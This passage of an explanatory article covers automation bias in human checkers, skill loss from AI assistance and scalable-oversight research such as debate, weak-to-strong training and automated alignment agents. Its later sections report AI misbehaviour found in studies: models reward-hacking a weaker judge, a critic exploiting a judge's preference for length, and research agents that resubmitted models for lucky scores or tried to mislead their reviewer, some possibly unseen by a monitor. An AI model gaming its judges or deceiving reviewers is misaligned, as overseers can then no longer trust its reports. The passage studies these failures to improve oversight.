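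*Who could benefit the most from using a computer-aided detection system* found smaller gains. Specialists went from detecting 81.1% of cancers to 84.3%, and radiologists in training went from 75.4% to 78.0%.

Gains like these did not clearly carry over to ordinary clinics. According to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*, American radiologists used the software on 74% of mammograms in 2008. But Fenton and colleagues, using data from 1998 to 2002, had found that it made radiologists less accurate overall, and a 2011 study found more false alarms and no increase in the share of cancers detected. Fenton's study was observational, so other differences between clinics may explain part of the result. These findings concern old software, so they are a poor guide to how well current AI reads mammograms, but they are a useful warning that a checker can do well in a trial and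 still not help the people who use it every day.

AI fact-checks did not make people significantly worse at telling true headlines from false ones overall, but fact-checks written by people widened the gap between belief in true and false headlines by about 18 percentage points. Readers may have had little to gain from ChatGPT's answers because the human fact-checks worked mainly by increasing belief in true headlines, and ChatGPT confirmed only three of the 20 true ones. A more accurate model might do much better.

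### What reduces overreliance

The most promising remedy is to have people commit to a judgement before they see the checker's verdict. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* compared showing the software's marks immediately with showing them only after participants had searched the image and given an answer, which they could then change. With the delay, participants missed fewer cancers in total without raising more false alarms. However, they missed 11% of the cancers that the software had correctly marked, compared with 6% when they saw the marks immediately. Delaying the marks also worked better than letting people choose whether to see them.

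For code, this suggests hiding the AI reviewer's comments until the programmer has read the riskiest parts of a change and decided whether to approve it. Hiding type errors would make no sense, because a type checker finds them far more reliably than a person does.

Telling people to be careful is much less effective. In a second flight-simulator experiment, Skitka tested several remedies on 144 students. Students with ordinary training followed an average of 3.84 of the aid's six wrong instructions, while those who learned about automation bias and the errors it causes followed 2.59. Ordering students to verify every instruction made no clear difference, nor did displaying the word "Verify" beside each one or having students work in pairs. None of these measures, including the training, reduced the number of events that students missed when the aid gave no alert. This is discouraging for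 efforts to prevent the green-checkmark effect, because a pass, like a missing alert, means that the tool found nothing.

General reminders have also done poorly with news. *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions* repeated another of Pennycook's experiments, in which thinking about the accuracy of one headline made people more selective about what they would share. The repeat found no effect among the first 701 participants, and only a small effect in the combined data after 882 more took part.

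Making people accountable has a similarly weak record. Mosier and colleagues told some pilots that they would have to answer for their performance, and this had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but this may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable.

Telling people specifically how a checker fails may help. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* reports that people detect cancers better when they hear about the software's fallibility. It explains that a mark draws attention to one area, and people then search the others less. In *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology*, radiologists took the software's false alarm rate into account when the software reported cancer but not when it reported none. This is a smaller mistake than it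 sounds, because the value of a pass depends much more on how many errors the checker misses. A message about a pass should therefore give the miss rate.

Labelling what the checker has approved removes the false reassurance about everything else. When Pennycook and colleagues added "TRUE" stamps to three quarters of the true headlines, people were willing to share only 26.9% of the unlabelled false ones, slightly less than with no labels. The share of people who thought unlabelled headlines had passed a check fell from 38% to 16%. But people also became less willing to share true headlines that nobody had checked.

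Showing the evidence behind a verdict can help only if people look at it. Participants in Ding's study mostly ignored the citations they were given. Those in DeVerna's study got ChatGPT's written answers as well as its verdicts, but did not become better judges overall. Evidence is probably more useful when people can check it in seconds, as with an invoice on which the old and new discount rules give different totals.

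Planted errors, which the previous section used to measure checkers, can also keep people alert. Airport security systems insert images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage, then tell screeners whether they spotted the weapons. A software team could similarly plant bugs in code under review, provided someone removes them before release. None of the experiments above tested this, so we don't yet know whether it would help people review AI output.

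Removing the badge altogether can leave people unsure whether the check ran. Microsoft's *The spelling check is complete* describes how the company removed the message of that name because it seemed useless. People complained within hours because they could no longer tell when the check had finished, and Microsoft soon restored the message. Google compromised in 2023 by replacing the padlock in its Chrome browser with a neutral icon that opens the site's settings.

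### Rewriting "All checks passed"

The programmer who is reviewing the new discount rule could see this message instead:

```
3 checks finished. Nobody has compared the new discount
rule with the contract.

The type checker found no errors, but two casts switch off checking at lines 88 and 140. All 212 tests passed, but the AI wrote the 9 tests of the new rule. The AI reviewer read only 5 of the 12 changed functions, and in our last audit it missed 6 of 20 planted errors.

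Next: use the contract to work out the price of 7 items
at $19.99 with 15% off. Then open the program's answer
and the AI reviewer's comments.
```

The first line still shows that the checks have finished, so the programmer will not wonder whether they ran. It also identifies the most important thing the checks did not cover, and avoids the word "passed" and the colour green. Giving the number of functions the reviewer read keeps the programmer from assuming that it approved the other seven.

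The last instruction makes the programmer reach a judgement before seeing the program's answer. It also exposes an ambiguity about when to round. Taking 15% off the total and then rounding gives $118.94, but rounding the discounted price of each item first gives $118.93. All 212 tests could pass with either method, because the AI that chose the method also wrote the tests of the new rule. The programmer can find out which price is right only from the contract or the person who wrote it.

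This message is much longer than the original, and people who see 50 like it a day will stop reading them. A team could show the full version only for changes that affect money, private data or security, and show just the first line for other changes.

Nobody has tested this wording, but a team could test it fairly easily by planting one error in each of a set of changes and choosing at random which message the reviewer sees. If reviewers catch 40% of the errors with the old message and 60% with the new one, the team would need about 100 reviews with each message to have a good chance of detecting the difference. It should also record how long the reviews take and how much correct code people change, since reviewers would also catch more errors if the new message only made them suspicious of everything.

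## The human skills that checkers still need

People can learn from a clear message what the automated checks left out, but someone still has to check those parts. People have usually learned the skills for this by doing the job themselves, and AI is now taking over much of that job.

### The work left over in a payroll program

Suppose an AI writes a payroll program and 2,000 tests for a company with 800 employees, and the program passes every test. At least five tasks remain for people.

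A person has to define what counts as correct. The employees' contract promises one and a half times the usual rate after 40 hours a week, and the company pays everyone every two weeks. The AI's program instead pays overtime only after 80 hours per pay period. An employee on $20 an hour who works 46 hours one week and 34 the next should earn 40 × $20 + 6 × $30 + 34 × $20 = $1,660, but the program pays her 80 × $20 = $1,600. The tests miss this because each one uses the same hours in both weeks, which gives the same total under either rule. An experienced payroll clerk would probably think of uneven weeks straight away.

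Somebody also has to choose the checker. Another 2,000 tests from the same AI would probably repeat its misreading. Running last year's timesheets through the new program and comparing the results with the old pay slips would expose the misreading, provided the old program followed the contract. The person choosing needs to know how each kind of checker fails, but doesn't need to be able to write the program.

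Some verdicts will be unclear. The comparison might show that nine employees' pay differs by one cent, which could be harmless rounding, an error in the new program or an old error that nobody noticed. Setting the comparison to ignore one-cent differences would remove the message without identifying the cause.

Rejected cases can be more urgent. The program rejects any timesheet with more than 100 hours in a week, and a caretaker who stayed on site through a flood has recorded 110. If payday is tomorrow, someone has to ring the caretaker's manager, or pay for an ordinary week and correct the amount later.

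Finally, someone has to be accountable for the result. An employee who is underpaid by $60 will complain to the company, which owes the money regardless of the test results. Naming a responsible person achieves little unless that person has time to check the payroll and authority to stop it. Recording what the person checked also helps. Liu and colleagues propose attaching such records to an AI's reasoning, so that later users can see who validated which claim and within what limits. Here, the payroll manager might record that they compared the overtime rule with the contract but did not check the pension deductions.

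### Whether expertise can move to specifications

Once someone has settled the overtime rule, it applies to all 800 employees on every payday, and another company with the same contract could reuse it. The main argument for optimism about automated checking is that experts write specifications instead of reading outputs, so a few of them can serve many people.

Experts had already vetted Mathlib's definition of the Riemann Hypothesis, so most of the work of checking Alpöge's proof required no number theory.

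On this view, some skills can safely disappear. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, expect that remembering function syntax will matter less than designing a system well. They note that accounting software let people stop doing raw calculations and instead look for better bookkeeping and tax strategies.

However, the supply of vetted statements is still limited. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford symposium brings together Fields medalists and AI researchers* (2026) reports Kevin Buzzard's complaint that formal libraries are full of gaps because most mathematicians don't formalise anything.

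The opposing view is that people learn to write specifications by doing the work. The clerk thinks of uneven weeks because she used to calculate pay for them by hand and heard from the employees she had underpaid. If a program does all the calculating from now on, her successor may know the contract by heart and still not think of uneven weeks.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made this argument about industrial plants and aircraft in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate what they can and leave people to supervise the machine and take over when it fails. But skills fade without use, and people learn how a process behaves only by acting on it and seeing the results. Classroom teaching doesn't replace this experience, because people understand and remember little of what they are taught if they don't also practice it. People also tend to have to take over when something unusual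 has gone wrong, so they need more skill than they did for ordinary operation.

Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of the former manual operators who supervised them, and she did not expect later generations of operators to have those skills. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on operator training, because their operators so rarely have to step in.

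Her paper is a short argument that draws on earlier studies, not an experiment. Part of it concerns operators who have only seconds or minutes to act, whereas a payroll manager can stop and read the contract. But her point about practice and feedback doesn't depend on how much time people have.

The two views differ on whether writing specifications is enough practice. It could be, if the writers find out when their specifications were wrong. Someone who specifies the 80-hour limit and then has to deal with the complaint learns much the same lesson as someone who made the mistake by hand. But if a few experts write the specifications for everyone, only those few get the practice, and it is unclear where their successors would come from.

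### Evidence from colonoscopy

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI software to mark possible growths on the screen. They compared 795 colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without it in the three months after. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

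*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of deskilling and treats this result as an early signal. The doctors were not randomly assigned, so a change in patients, the season or an existing trend could explain some of the fall. The 95% interval is also wide, from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

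| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The only significant change was that the less experienced doctors improved while they had the software. After losing it, neither group did significantly better or worse than at the start. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the deskilling in Poland may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for some of their procedures when Budzyń's team measured them.

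This is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out lasting harm. The experienced doctors' results are still consistent with a fall of about five percentage points. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. All seven also had many more months of practice by then, which could have hidden a loss.

### Evidence from programming

Shen and Tamkin studied how AI assistance affects people learning a new skill. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with an unfamiliar Python library, and randomly assigned half to have an AI assistant based on GPT-4o. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on average, and had not finished the tasks significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, the skill that matters most for checking AI-written code.

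How people used the assistant seemed to matter too. Seven people asked it only conceptual questions and averaged 65% on the quiz. Four repeatedly asked it to debug or verify their code and averaged 24%, the lowest score of any group. They were also the slowest. These groups are tiny, and because people chose their own approach, those who understood least may have asked for the most help.

*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), a study of 55 students, offers similar evidence. Immediately after the session, 85% of those who had worked without AI could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 48% of those who had used it. But on one task the students without AI had worked for nearly twice as long, which may explain some of the difference. Remembering a line also doesn't mean a student could find a mistake in it.

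None of these studies shows what happens to people's skill when they still produce the work but a machine checks it. The colonoscopy studies come close, since looking for growths resembles looking for errors, but the doctors kept looking while the software ran. Shen and Tamkin's four programmers had help with both checking and repairs.

Automated checking might sometimes build skill. The programmers without AI ran into more errors, and Shen and Tamkin think that resolving these errors themselves helped them learn. Python's error messages are a simple kind of automated check, so people may get useful practice from a checker that reports faults but lose it when an AI also fixes them. Researchers could test this by giving each trainee a checker that only reports faults, one that also repairs them, or no checker, and later asking all of them to find planted errors without help.

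*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that records of AI use cover huge numbers of people but don't show what those people can do without AI, while controlled studies measure this only on a small scale. The paper does not claim that AI has already eroded learning across the workforce.

### A shortage of people who can check

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that human capacity to verify work is becoming the scarce resource in the economy. More computing power keeps lowering the cost of producing work, but the cost of verifying it depends on people's time and experience. They also expect fewer people to have that experience, because companies are automating the junior jobs where people gain it. They call this the "Missing Junior Loop".

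In their model, a society's stock of expertise S changes at the rate

δ × E^γ × (W + σP)^(1−γ) − d × S,

where E is time spent in education, W is time spent on routine work and P is time spent on simulated practice. The fidelity σ, from 0 to 1, measures how good a substitute the simulation is for real work. The number γ sets how much theory matters compared with practice, δ sets the overall speed of learning, and d is the rate at which expertise fades.

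Suppose theory and practice matter equally, so γ is 1/2, and nobody uses simulations. If AI takes over three quarters of routine work, new expertise forms at half the previous rate, and the stock of expertise eventually halves. Making up for this through education alone would take four times as much education. If routine work disappears, no amount of education produces any new expertise.

These results follow from the formula that Catalini and colleagues chose, not from data. In the formula, time spent checking outputs or writing specifications adds nothing to skill, so it assumes Bainbridge's side of the argument and can't settle it. Murray's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify* cites a fall of around 16% in employment among younger workers in jobs exposed to AI. This fits the model but doesn't measure skill.

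Catalini and colleagues describe a second problem, the "Codifier's Curse", in which experts' corrections become training data for the systems that replace them. When the payroll manager explains why the caretaker's 110 hours are genuine, a developer can use the explanation to automate the next such case. This would also reduce the need for experts on familiar problems, which might ease the shortage of those experts. Catalini and colleagues still expect a growing gap on new and longer tasks.

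They think companies will increasingly make money by taking responsibility for AI output, which Catalini calls "liability as a service". For example, an insurer could cover payroll errors like the missing $60. But to set a price, it would have to estimate how often such errors occur, and that again requires someone who can recognise them.

### Tao on the aims of mathematics

A payroll program only has to pay people correctly, but Terence Tao thinks that solving problems in mathematics is only a means to broader ends. According to The Indian Express, he argued in a lecture at Caltech on 9 October 2026 that blindly optimising for solving problems is now "actively harmful to the long-term health of mathematics". He compared open problems to lighthouses, which help people explore but are not destinations. Failed attempts and partial progress can be worth more than the solution, so reaching it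 too quickly with AI may prevent people from finding other ideas on the way.

At the Stanford symposium, Tao proposed judging a proof by whether someone can give a talk about it and take questions. By that standard, much of the work on the Riemann Hypothesis remains, even though several kernels have accepted the proof. CafeF reports that in a later talk at Harvard he listed posing new questions, explaining theorems and directing the tools as work for people.

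This argument is weaker for someone who only needs to know whether a theorem is true so they can use it for a practical purpose. People can also study a proof after a machine has found it. But the argument does raise a difficulty for the optimistic view of specifications. In the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026), Tao attributes AI's success to mature theories and textbooks. People developed those theories by working on problems. Mathlib's experts could check a definition of the Riemann Hypothesis because earlier mathematicians had worked out which concepts were useful.

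### Keeping the skill

The most direct way to keep a skill in use is to check some work unaided from time to time. A payroll manager could calculate ten pay slips by hand each quarter before looking at the program's answers. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant themselves for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. None of the studies above tested such a routine, but the Norwegian doctors' results after they stopped using AI are consistent with the idea that skills survive if people return to unaided work.

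These exercises may need supervision. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about a quarter still did, despite explicit warnings.

Reviewing specifications gives people practice in the work that checkers leave to them. One person could write the overtime rule while another compares it with the contract and tries to invent an employee whom the rule would underpay. The Annals project showed that review can find mistakes, but not that reviewers become better at writing specifications. Reviewers could use the fidelity audit described earlier to compare the rule with the contract, but it is also largely untested.

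Trainees could audit a sample of the outputs that passed. To learn from this, they need to judge each output and then find out whether they were right, so an expert has to check at least some of their work. Catalini and colleagues argue that juniors who work beside experts learn which details matter and which they can ignore. If only one in 500 passed outputs is wrong, a trainee who audits 100 will probably see no errors, so the sample should include planted errors. Bainbridge warned that artificially increasing a system's failures would make operators distrust it, so trainees should know that some errors are deliberate. The argument for this practice is based on her reasoning about feedback, not on a trial.

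In ordinary work, people can also ask AI to explain a fault and then fix the fault themselves. Shen and Tamkin's results support this only weakly, because the people they studied chose their own approach. Bumiller reports in *Why one of the world’s greatest mathematicians is on a ‘war footing’* that Tao and other mathematicians want stronger oral defences for students. A payroll team could similarly ask whoever approves the program to explain, without AI, why the employee with uneven weeks should receive $1,660.

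## From everyday checking to overseeing AI that people cannot evaluate

A payroll manager with enough time can work out what any employee should earn. Some AI work, such as a computer system too large for anyone to understand or research that no expert can follow, is harder to judge. *Scalable oversight* means supervising AI systems on tasks where people can't judge the output unaided. Most research on it concerns training, in which an AI learns to produce whatever its supervisor approves, including wrong answers if the supervisor approves them.

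### How the idea developed

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues listed scalable oversight among five research problems. They were mainly concerned that it would take too much time and money for a person to examine everything an AI does, so the AI has to learn from occasional careful verdicts and from signals that are easier to get but less reliable.

Three papers in 2018 proposed ways to oversee work that people can't judge even once. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed *iterated amplification*, which *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises as combining the answers to easier subquestions. A person splits a hard question into parts, copies of an AI answer them, and the person combines the answers. Developers then train a new AI to give the combined answer directly, and repeat the process with that AI and harder questions. Irving,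 Christiano and Amodei proposed *debate*, and Leike, Krueger and colleagues proposed *recursive reward modelling*.

### The main methods

Suppose an AI submits a 50,000-line change to a hospital's software and claims that the software never mixes up two patients' records. No reviewer has time to read the whole change.

In *assisted critique*, a person judges the change with help from a critic model such as CriticGPT. This works only if the person can judge each criticism.

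*Recursive reward modelling* applies the same idea repeatedly. It relies on a *reward model*, which learns to predict people's verdicts, like the one used to train CriticGPT.

1. Developers train helper AIs on tasks that people can judge, such as finding every line that reads a patient's record.
2. People use these helpers to evaluate harder work, such as the whole change.
3. A reward model learns to predict the assisted verdicts, and developers use its predictions to train a stronger AI.
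4. The stronger AI becomes a helper for evaluating even harder work.

A fault in an early helper can affect every later stage. If the helper never detects records that two patients share, people will approve changes that mishandle those records, and the reward model will learn to approve such changes too.

In *debate*, two AIs argue opposite sides before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could work for code. One AI, the defender, argues for a change, and the other, the critic, claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The defender traces the function step by step. The critic disputes one step, which uses a software library, and the defender cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the documentation covers a different version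 from the one in use. The judge can settle this by looking up a version number, without understanding the rest of the code.

In *weak-to-strong training*, a weaker model stands in for a human supervisor and labels examples without help. A stronger model learns from those labels, and researchers test whether it becomes more accurate than the weaker model.

### Why debate could work in theory

A small part of a debate can settle a very large question. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about whether White can force a win within 20 moves in a chess-like game. With 30 legal moves at each turn, there are more than 10⁵⁷ ways to play, so the judge can't check them all. Alice, who says White can win, plays White, and Bob plays Black. If she is right and plays perfectly, she wins whatever Bob does, but if she is wrong, Bob can stop her by playing perfectly. The judge only has to look at how one game ends.

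Irving and colleagues used this idea to prove that a judge with limited time who watches two perfect debaters can settle any problem in the complexity class PSPACE, which includes every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. With the same amount of time, a judge who checks a single written proof can settle the problems in a class called NP. Most researchers believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

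The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, that each tries to defeat the other, and that the judge decides the last small question correctly. If two mediocre players replaced Alice and Bob, the result of their game would be weak evidence of whether White could have forced a win.

### Obfuscated arguments

Real AIs have limited computing power, and this creates the *obfuscated arguments problem*, which Beth Barnes described in 2020. Suppose Alice defends a false claim with 100 subclaims, all of which must be true for her argument to hold. Bob knows the claim is false, so at least one subclaim must be false, but he can't work out which. If only one is false, he has a 1% chance of challenging the right one. Alice doesn't need to know which subclaim is false for this to happen. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the problem arose naturally in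 earlier experiments.

An earlier remedy was to make debaters write out the whole argument in detail, but this gives up the advantage of examining only a small part of it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose *prover-estimator debate* instead:

1. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each one is true.
3. Alice picks a probability and says whether it is too high or too low.
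4. They debate that subclaim in the same way, until they reach a question that a person can judge.

Bob no longer has to find the flaw. If Alice has hidden one that neither of them can locate, he can assign low probabilities to her subclaims, and she can't reliably show that any particular probability is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can win on average using an amount of computation comparable to Alice's.

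However, this method rejects some correct arguments. If Bob gives each of 100 independent subclaims a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is only 37%. Alice therefore needs a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities. Many mathematical proofs are unstable because they need every step. A proof kernel can still check them because it does not have to estimate whether each step is valid.

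An early version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by the way it defined stability. Three of its authors later found and corrected the error.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler method for the same class of problems. Suppose both sides accept that a statistical assumption is justified if most of the 99 papers on it are correct and support it. Alice says that 66 do. If the assumption is not justified, at most 49 do, so she is wrong about at least 17. Bob picks one of the 66 at random and has at least a 26% chance of finding a false subclaim. Ten independent picks would find one about 95% of the time.

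If Alice instead says that exactly 50 papers support the assumption, a single mistake could reverse the conclusion, and Bob might have to check all 50. In this method, he can point out that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, and she loses. This rule seems reasonable when people have to judge each paper, because they will sometimes be wrong.

Each paper may need a debate of its own. If Bob has at least a 1 in 4 chance of picking a false subclaim at every level of argument, he has at least a 1 in 64 chance of following the error through three levels. A few hundred repetitions would probably catch the error, whereas checking every branch could mean examining 99³, or about 970,000, subclaims. Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do substantially better if its only access to human judgement is through answers to questions. But the theorem gives no protection if people consistently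 misjudge the final questions.

### What experiments have found

In 2022 Bowman, Hyun and colleagues tested an early form of scalable oversight on questions that experts could answer but the participants mostly could not. People who discussed the questions with an unreliable AI did better than the AI alone or people alone. When the answers are known, researchers can check a method before anyone has to rely on it.

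In many debate experiments, only the debaters could read the passage that contained the answer. In 2024 Khan, Hughes and colleagues found that, in this setting, debate helped judges more than *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for one answer. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found more mixed results that year on problems without hidden information. This suggests that some of debate's benefit came from the debaters quoting evidence that the judge couldn't see.

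*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured how oversight changes as the supervised AI becomes stronger. It used Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a 400-point gap means the stronger player should win 10 games out of 11. It also considered supervision in stages, where a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every stage has to succeed, so five stages with a 95% chance each would all succeed only 77% of the time.

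For a gap of 400 points in general ability, Engels and colleagues estimated that oversight by debate would succeed 51.7% of the time, compared with 50% for a judge who guessed. Their estimates for three other games, in which random guessing almost never works, were between 9% and 14%. In general, the chance of success fell further as the gap grew. These figures come from older models playing simplified games, so they are not forecasts. But the researchers did find that more capable judges performed better in the debate game, while more capable debaters were not much better at misleading them.

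In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) asked when a critic helps a weaker AI judge. The judge could see the problem and the proposed answer, so the debaters had no hidden evidence to reveal. In three of five pairs of models, a critic raised the judge's combined score for recognising right and wrong answers by 7 to 16 points compared with consultancy. It made no clear difference in the other two.

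In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other pairs, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge checked less once it had a critic's opinion to summarise, which resembles human overreliance. A single criticism provided most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument had no measurable benefit.

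Debate isn't always the best format for weak judges. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two AIs try to resolve their disagreement together. Compared with debate, this helped the weakest judge by 6.3% on average but made two stronger judges slightly worse. The comparison covered only one pair of AIs.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested people as well as AI judges. They ran five experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological topics. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate in which Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and chose again. The share who chose correctly rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI argued for one answer instead, the share barely changed, from 51.3% to 48.8%.

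This is encouraging, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Based on the percentages, about 92 people appear to have judged these debates, too few to show clearly that they did better than chance. The group also started below 50%, so it had more room to improve than the consultancy group. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall could have been due to chance.

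### Training with debate

A method that helps a judge once may fail when an AI trains against that judge for a long time. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) studied this with mathematics problems. A Gemini model wrote solutions, and a weaker Gemini model judged them. In ordinary training, the reward was the share of the judge's eight votes that accepted the solution. In debate training, the stronger model also played a critic, whose reward was the remaining share.

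Without the critic, the judge's approval kept rising after accuracy began to fall. The model was learning to satisfy the judge rather than solve the problems. With the critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer. The table shows the highest accuracy under each kind of training.

| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|
| Weaker judge alone | 72.6% |
| Weaker judge with a critic | 74.7% |
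| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed 2.1 of the 4.7 points between the weaker judge and the correct answers, or about 45%. The lasting accuracy matters more than the extra two points, because when nobody knows the correct answers, developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and they should stop training.

But the critic could exploit the judge too. In early trials, the judge favoured long answers, so the critic's criticisms grew longer and it won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting criticisms to 150 words, though the limit also prevented the critic from explaining complicated errors. They discovered the problem and tested the fix on questions with known answers. The problem would be harder to notice on tasks where debate is needed.

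### Learning from a weaker supervisor

A model may become more accurate than the model that labelled its training data. Suppose a weak model labels film reviews as positive or negative and gets 20% wrong at random. A stronger model that already understands language and is trained on those labels may learn the general rule more easily than it memorises the mistakes. If the weak model instead mislabels every sarcastic review, its errors follow a pattern that the stronger model can learn.

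Burns, Izmailov and colleagues tested this idea in 2023. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) summarises their finding that a model at the level of GPT-4 could recover much of the gap between itself and its GPT-2-level teacher. The usual measure is

(student's score − teacher's score) / (score with correct labels − teacher's score).

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 72%, and the same student trained on correct labels 80%, the student has recovered 60% of the gap.

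*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) is a theoretical analysis of how large this improvement can be in simple networks under idealised conditions. It finds that the student's error can be proportional to the square of the teacher's, so cutting the teacher's error to a tenth would cut the student's to a hundredth.

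*Trust Functions* (2026) notes that real students still trail models trained on correct labels, and that a teacher's confident mistakes can do far more damage on unfamiliar material. The formula requires correct labels, so for a task that no person can judge, nobody knows how much of the gap the student has recovered.

### AI agents as alignment researchers

AI agents have begun to do some *alignment* research, which is work on making AI systems behave as people intend. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) introduced agents that looked for better weak-to-strong training methods. Anthropic reports that the agents outperformed human researchers.

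*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) extended this approach to ten problems, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small model. Each attempt could use about 30 minutes of training, and a run could last up to 48 hours.

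The main score was the share of the gap between the original model and a perfect result that a method closed. Raising a benchmark score from 40% to 70% closes half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined several benchmarks with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven results. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, its ordinary average is 57%, but its geometric mean is 40%. The study also included other checks:

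| Check | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions | Reject methods that clearly make the model less capable |
| A benchmark hidden from the agents | Detect methods that only suit the visible benchmarks |
| Petri, an AI tool that tries to provoke bad behaviour in conversation | Test behaviour outside fixed benchmarks |
| Training larger models with the same method | See whether it works only on small models |

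Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the problem. For all ten problems, the top method also improved the score on the hidden benchmark. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap across several runs, compared with an average of 20% for ideas from six human researchers.

That comparison exaggerates the difference because it sets the agents' best methods against the average human idea. The best human idea came much closer, and Anthropic puts Claude's advantage over it at 20%. The humans also had up to eight hours to propose a method and couldn't revise it after seeing results, while the agents' best score came from about 150 attempts. If 150 equally good methods had random measurement errors of about 3 points, the highest score would typically be about 8 points too high. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias and do not treat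 the result as a direct comparison.

A monitor flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer that approved its methods. None of the final methods came from a flagged attempt, but the monitor also ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and may have missed some cheating.

In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The trained model closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. Sonnet had been optimising for that audit, so the 65% is weaker evidence than a score on a hidden test would have been.

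### What carries over from everyday checking

All this work has a specification gap. Chen and colleagues tested for deception by checking whether a model under pressure states something it knows to be false. A model could pass this test and still mislead a user by leaving out an important fact, just as the faulty sorting program could meet an incomplete specification.

The problem of shared errors recurs here too. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured error correlations between about 0.66 and 0.97 in panels of copies of one AI model. By the formula for judge panels given earlier, nine such judges are equivalent to between 1.0 and 1.4 independent ones.

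Combining several studies can also lead to overconfidence. Suppose five studies each conclude that an AI is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five are wrong is one in 100,000. But if they share an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and all five would be wrong if it were, that chance is at least 5%. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that this could produce a badly mistaken safety assessment even if each study states its own uncertainty correctly.

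They also expect training to concentrate errors where reviewers are least likely to notice them, because AI learns to produce work that people approve. In the same way, selecting for output that passes a checker can make a high pass rate weak evidence. People could then mistake good scores on ten measured problems for proof that a model is safe.

### What is different

Payroll rules can be ambiguous, but an employer and employees can usually agree on what someone should be paid. "Safe" and "honest" have no definition that people agree on to the same extent. For example, people disagree about how an AI should weigh privacy against preventing harm, and a benchmark only records its designers' choices.

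The effects of a mistake may also appear too late. Bun's developers found 19 errors after merging the AI-written version and fixed them. Bowkis and colleagues point out that science also often corrects itself this way, as later experiments expose earlier mistakes. But if a mistaken assessment leads someone to release a dangerous AI, the AI could cause serious harm before anyone discovers the error.

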